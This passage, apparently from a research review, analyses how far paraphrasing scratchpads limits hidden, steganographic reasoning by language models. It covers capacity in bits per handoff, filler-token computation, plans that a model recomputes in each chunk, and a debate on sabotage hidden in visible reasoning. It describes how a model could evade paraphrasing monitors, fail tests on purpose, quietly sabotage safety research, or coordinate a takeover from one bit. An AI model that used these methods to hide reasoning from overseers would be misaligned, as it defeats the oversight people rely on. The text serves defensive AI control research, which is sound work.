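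They also said code might be harder to paraphrase, which seems to contradict the first list, but reasoning about a program in prose is different from writing the program. "Sort the records first, then remove duplicates" can be reworded in many ways. The code that does it has fewer equivalents, and if a paraphraser renames a variable in one chunk but not the next, the program stops working. The one relevant trial is the ChatDev experiment described earlier, in which far fewer attempts succeeded with paraphrasing. Leaving code unaltered would avoid this damage, but its optional choices could still carry information.

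There is almost no direct evidence on how paraphrasing affects proofs. The maths tests check final answers or ask a judge how good the working looks, and either method could miss a broken argument with a correct conclusion. For example, a paraphrase that changes "if" to "if and only if" makes a claim stronger, and the proof may not support the stronger claim. Proofs written in a formal language are safer to rewrite, because a proof checker can reject any version that no longer holds. Software tests offer similar but weaker protection for code.

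A paraphraser can make a quotation inaccurate by changing a single word, which matters when a model is comparing contracts or checking a citation. No one appears to have measured how often paraphrasers make such changes in scratchpads. The software could prevent them by replacing each quoted passage with a marker before paraphrasing, then copying the original wording back from the source document. The model could then not control the wording of a quotation, but it could still hide information through its choice of passages to quote.

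## What can a model still compute within a small bit limit?

Rewriting every chunk takes time and money and somewhat reduces accuracy, but it lets the overseer limit how much hidden information one chunk can pass to the next. The limit doesn't apply inside a chunk, where the model still reads its own original wording and can use any code it knows.

If a paraphraser rewrites a 100 KB scratchpad (about 25,000 tokens) one kilobyte at a time, the model writes about 250 tokens between rewrites, with about 100 handoffs in total. If the 2023 figure of 3 bits per KB holds, about 300 hidden bits get through. Without paraphrasing, ordinary text of that length could carry about 61,500 hidden bits.

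A model can compute a fair amount in 250 tokens. The 60-layer model described earlier could perform up to 15,000 dependent steps. The small Llama model that Viteri and colleagues trained solved more than half of a set of grade-school maths problems with scratchpads of only 100 tokens. Hidden reasoning would probably need more tokens than this open reasoning, but a short computation could still start and finish between two rewrites.

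Shorter chunks would help, but they are harder to paraphrase. In a blog post accompanying their paper, Roger and Greenblatt list short scratchpads among the threats they don't tackle directly. They worry that a model could use even a short scratchpad to think about its overseer and how to behave during training.

### Small states and long computations

A bit limit restricts how much a model can secretly remember from one chunk to the next. Whether that matters depends on the size of the running state, meaning everything the next chunk needs to know in order to carry on:

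| What the model has to remember | Bits | Handoffs needed at 3 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 |
| Which of five cups hides a ball | 2.3 | 1 |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | 10 | 4 |
| The order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards | 226 | 76 |
| A kilobyte of ordinary prose | about 615 | 205 |

The last row needs more handoffs than the scratchpad has. The second needs only one, because the ball's position takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits and each new position replaces the old one. If a model can secretly follow 25 moves of the shell game within a chunk, it has to pass on only the ball's position after the last of them, so it could follow 2,500 moves in 100 chunks. The model can reread the list of moves in the question and use the number of chunks already written to work out where to resume.

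A problem can be hard even if solving it requires remembering very little. Schulz and colleagues point out that this shell game is complete for a class of problems called NC¹, which includes deciding whether a logical formula is true. "Complete" means that any problem in the class can be converted into a shell game, though possibly a very long one. Given enough chunks, a model could therefore evaluate complicated formulas while remembering only which of five cups the ball is under.

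### Why an average of 3 bits may not be enough

A capacity of 3 bits per handoff seems to leave room to spare for a 2.3-bit state. But the 2023 figure is an average, and Roger and Greenblatt's formula gives the same average for channels that behave very differently. The table applies it to a five-valued state that usually arrives correctly, and to a 30-bit message that arrives intact 12% of the time and is otherwise scrambled:

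| What crosses each handoff | Average information | All of 10 handoffs succeed | All of 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-valued state, right 99.9% of the time | 2.3 bits | 99% | 90% |
| Five-valued state, right 99% of the time | 2.2 bits | 90% | 37% |
| Five-valued state, right 90% of the time | 1.7 bits | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 30-bit message, intact 12% of the time | 3.1 bits | under 1 in a billion | practically never |

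The bottom row has the highest average but is useless for a long computation. It is also the row most like the schemes that did best in 2023.

In information theory, almost error-free communication is possible at any rate below a channel's capacity, but only if the sender spreads each message over many uses of the channel. A model following the ball can't wait that long, because it needs the current position before it can work out the next one. It could recompute the same position in ten successive chunks and hide it each time. If each copy has a 12% chance of surviving, at least one would survive 72% of the time, but the scratchpad would then have room for only ten updates instead of a hundred.

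Overseers shouldn't rely too heavily on this unreliability. The capacity figure doesn't rule out a code that passes a five-valued state correctly 99% of the time, since that takes only 2.2 bits. Shportko measured 14 bits per KB with a newer model, enough to fit the state six times in each KB. A model that runs millions of times may also need to succeed only occasionally, provided its failures don't look suspicious.

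### Work inside a forward pass

A model can do some computation without any hidden bits, including whatever it can do in one forward pass. In the discussion below Roger and Greenblatt's post, one participant compared a transformer's sequential steps to neuron firings, which take about a millisecond each. By that comparison, a forward pass in 2023 was equivalent to about half a second of human thinking, and the participant expected future models to stay below about ten seconds per pass.

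That comparison is a poor guide to which tasks a model can do. GPT-6 Astra can probably do some tasks without a scratchpad that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. This doesn't strictly conflict with the half-second estimate, which counts dependent steps rather than measuring task difficulty. A model can replace many of a person's steps with recalled knowledge and parallel work. But an overseer who assumed that a model could do little in half a second's worth of steps would have been badly wrong.

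The number of unseen steps also varies with the model's design. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Gemma 4 26B A4B, which writes one token at a time, with DiffusionGemma, a related model that drafts a block of text and refines it over several rounds. For Gemma 4, the longest possible chain of operations between readable points is at most 21,235. For DiffusionGemma, the bound is 608,016 if nobody can interpret what passes between the rounds, but only 23,571 if somebody can. The same bit limit and chunk length could therefore permit nearly 29 times as many unseen steps in DiffusionGemma as in Gemma 4 if what passes between the rounds is judged unreadable.

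*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* proposes a version of this measure that a developer can determine before training, from the architecture, the training recipe and how the model will be run. Scaling up ordinary transformers would probably raise it slowly, while designs that reason without text could raise it a lot. Reinforcement learning doesn't change the result, which is convenient but means the measure can't detect a code learned during that training. The measure would complement a bit limit because it covers the steps between pieces of text, while a bit limit covers information hidden in the text.

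### Parallel work over meaningless tokens

A model can also compute over filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. The dots are the same for every question, so they carry zero bits, and even a perfect paraphraser would have no information to remove.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed how this can work. They trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. (Each item is a short row of digits, and the model adds each column separately, ignoring carries.) There are too many triples for a small model to check at once, but dots let it divide the work:

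1. At each dot, the model adds one pair of items.
2. In the next layer, each dot's position looks for a third item that would bring that pair's total to zero.
3. At the answer, the model checks whether any of the dots found one.

With dots, the model was right every time on lists of 12 items. Without them, it scored 66%, close to chance. Longer lists need more dots because they have more pairs, but the procedure still has three stages. This is why filler can't replace a written scratchpad on a long shell game, where each move depends on the one before. Pfau and colleagues explain that with any number of dots polynomial in the input length, a transformer stays within TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems thought to exclude such games.

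The models also had trouble learning to use filler. When trained only on examples with dots, they did no better than models without dots. They learned to use the dots when the training included worked solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Worked solutions whose later steps depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, didn't help in eight of nine runs.

Large models seem to have picked up some of this ability without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains levelled off with more filler and eventually shrank. But the model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 gained nothing from dots, and the copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that learned to count before answering did poorly.

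Those equations form a chain of dependent calculations, so filler evidently helps with some sequential problems too. To find out how, Brauer and colleagues read the intermediate values from the models' internal states. The values appeared in the same order across successive layers with or without filler, but filler spread them over more positions. When DeepSeek V3 wrote its reasoning out, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler seems to have made short chains more reliable without making longer ones possible.

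*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 frontier models and found gains from filler of up to 13 percentage points, but none for some combinations of model, task and filler. On one multiplication test, Qwen3-235B still benefited when the researchers prevented the filler positions from attending to the question, so its gain there can't have come from working on the problem at those positions. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning didn't produce a lasting benefit.

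More worryingly for an overseer, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler let Claude Opus 4.5 meet a simple hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its visible task. They don't claim this would get past a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

Paraphrasing probably does little to stop this kind of computation, because the rewritten text gives the model about as many token positions to compute over as the original. Who supplies the text doesn't seem to matter much, since accuracy in Brauer and colleagues' tests rose both with filler that the researchers inserted and with filler that a model wrote itself.

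Reading a model's internal states may be a better check. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases without knowing the right answers in advance. But their tasks divided neatly into steps, and a real plan might not.

### Plans that each chunk can work out again

A model doesn't need to send itself anything it can work out again. The same weights process the same question in every chunk, so if the question leads the model to a conclusion in chunk 1, it will probably lead to the same conclusion in chunk 50, even if every hidden bit in between is lost.

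This applies to goals and general strategies in particular. Daniel Kokotajlo gives the example of a model that avoids helping with safety research by pursuing sensible but fruitless ideas. The model needs no hidden notes, because it can make the same choice independently in each chunk. He calls this "subtle strategic bias" and says paraphrasing does nothing about it.

A model that recomputes its hidden reasoning must fit all of it, plus any further progress, into one chunk, so a plan that takes 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning can't be recovered in 250. Schulz and colleagues saw a similar limit on a smaller scale. They changed one value in the hidden record that a trained model was keeping and checked whether the later values were still right. Some models could recompute the correct value within the first three or four steps, but none could after that. Either they carried the error forward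 or the rest of the record stopped making sense.

A transformer can process some long sequences without keeping a record, however. To find the remainder when a list of numbers is added up and divided by 3, it can combine all the numbers in parallel and write nothing down. The running state has three possible values, nearly as many as the shell game's five, yet the model may need no hidden bits. The size of the state therefore determines how many bits the model would need to pass it on, but an overseer must also check whether the model needs to pass it on.

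### Ruthenis's objection

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, has argued that paraphrasing is close to useless against capable models. A paraphraser reduces how much information passes from one step to the next, but Ruthenis sees no reason why this should affect secret planning more than honest work. If a model needs to pass on more information than the paraphraser lets through, training will teach it to write longer scratchpads. If the developer prevents this by penalising length, the penalty is what constrains the model, and the paraphraser is unnecessary.

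At 3 bits per KB, a plan that needs 3,000 hidden bits requires 1,000 KB of scratchpad instead of 100 KB, so a limit per kilobyte does little without a limit on total length. But on the figures above, a length limit alone would allow about 200 times as many hidden bits as both limits together.

Rewriting can also block results hidden in the wording while letting openly stated results reach the next chunk. Ruthenis replies that the hidden meaning could depend on the visible meaning instead of the wording. For example, a sentence about writing tests for a program might also mark a step in a plan to sabotage those tests, and any paraphrase would mark the same step.

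Kokotajlo answered with an example in which writing good code takes 100 steps of reasoning and writing code with a subtle security flaw takes 300. A model that had already worked out both chains could let each visible idea stand for a hidden one, and no paraphraser could stop it. But the model has to discover the hidden chain as it goes, recording each new result in text that still looks like an honest attempt to write good code. It can't do this if the next result calls for a visible idea that makes no sense at that point.

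Ruthenis accepted this. If the visible text doesn't depend on the hidden results, it is only filler for the hidden plan, and filler adds parallel work but no further sequential steps. He concluded that a paraphraser does confine scheming to a single forward pass. This goes slightly too far for a defence that works in chunks, since the model has a whole chunk to reason in before each rewrite. He also leaves out the choices a model can still make about the visible content, such as the order in which it tries several approaches to a program, which could carry information. Zhou and May's results suggest that such information would survive ordinary rewriting.

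The objection is right that paraphrasing doesn't remove a model's goals or the conclusions it can reach quickly. But a plan that requires long exploration uses up hidden bits, because the model has to encode each new finding that a later chunk will use.

### Setting a limit for a particular task

Roger and Greenblatt suggest finding an acceptable number of bits by experiment. A developer would train models to carry out a dangerous task while communicating as little as possible in ordinary, unparaphrased text. In their hypothetical example, the models run at full capacity for three days and exchange a million bits, about as much as they could secretly exchange in a year under the defence. If the models still can't find a way to break into a secure operating system, a year's worth of hidden bits is probably not enough to do it either. At 3 bits per KB, a million bits would take over 300 MB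 of text.

This test matches the amount of communication but may not match the amount of computation, because models might have far more time to think inside chunks over a year than they had in three days. They might also fail the test on purpose, a problem that Schulz raises for capability tests in general.

The other method starts from how much text a model can read at once. At 2 hidden bits per KB, a 100 KB limit allows 200 hidden bits. Roger and Greenblatt consider this too few for attacks that rely on complicated software bugs, if the explanation of a bug can't be compressed any further. But how far it can be compressed depends on what the reader already knows. If the model can find the same 1,000 bugs independently while working on each chunk, it needs only 10 bits to name one.

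Some actions need so little information that no useful bit limit would prevent them. Roger and Greenblatt concede that a single bit might be enough for several AI systems to coordinate a sudden takeover. An unreliable signal would make the attempt risky, since a system that acted on a false alarm would expose itself.

An overseer also needs to know what the model can do with no hidden bits. According to Schulz, testers may overestimate this ability if the model uses its reply as a scratchpad, and underestimate it if they don't give the model filler tokens to compute over. When the defence is rewriting, the test should also allow a full chunk of free reasoning, because the defence does.

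| Kind of computation | Does a bit limit bound it? | What else bounds it |
|---|---|---|
| Work in one forward pass | No | The model's architecture |
| Parallel work over filler or visible text | No | The architecture and the length of the text |
| Hidden reasoning within one chunk | No | The chunk's length |
| Plans that each chunk can work out again | No | What fits into one chunk |
| A long chain with a small running state | Only if the limit is below the size of the state or transfers often fail | The total length of the scratchpad |
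| A long chain that keeps accumulating new results | Yes | The total length of the scratchpad |

A bit limit by itself therefore can't serve as a limit on computation. It could, if combined with a known architecture, a fixed chunk length and a cap on the whole scratchpad, support the narrower claim that a model can't secretly complete a task whose hidden results take up more bits than the defence lets through. Making that claim requires knowing how many bits the task needs, and nobody appears to have published such a measurement for a realistic dangerous task.
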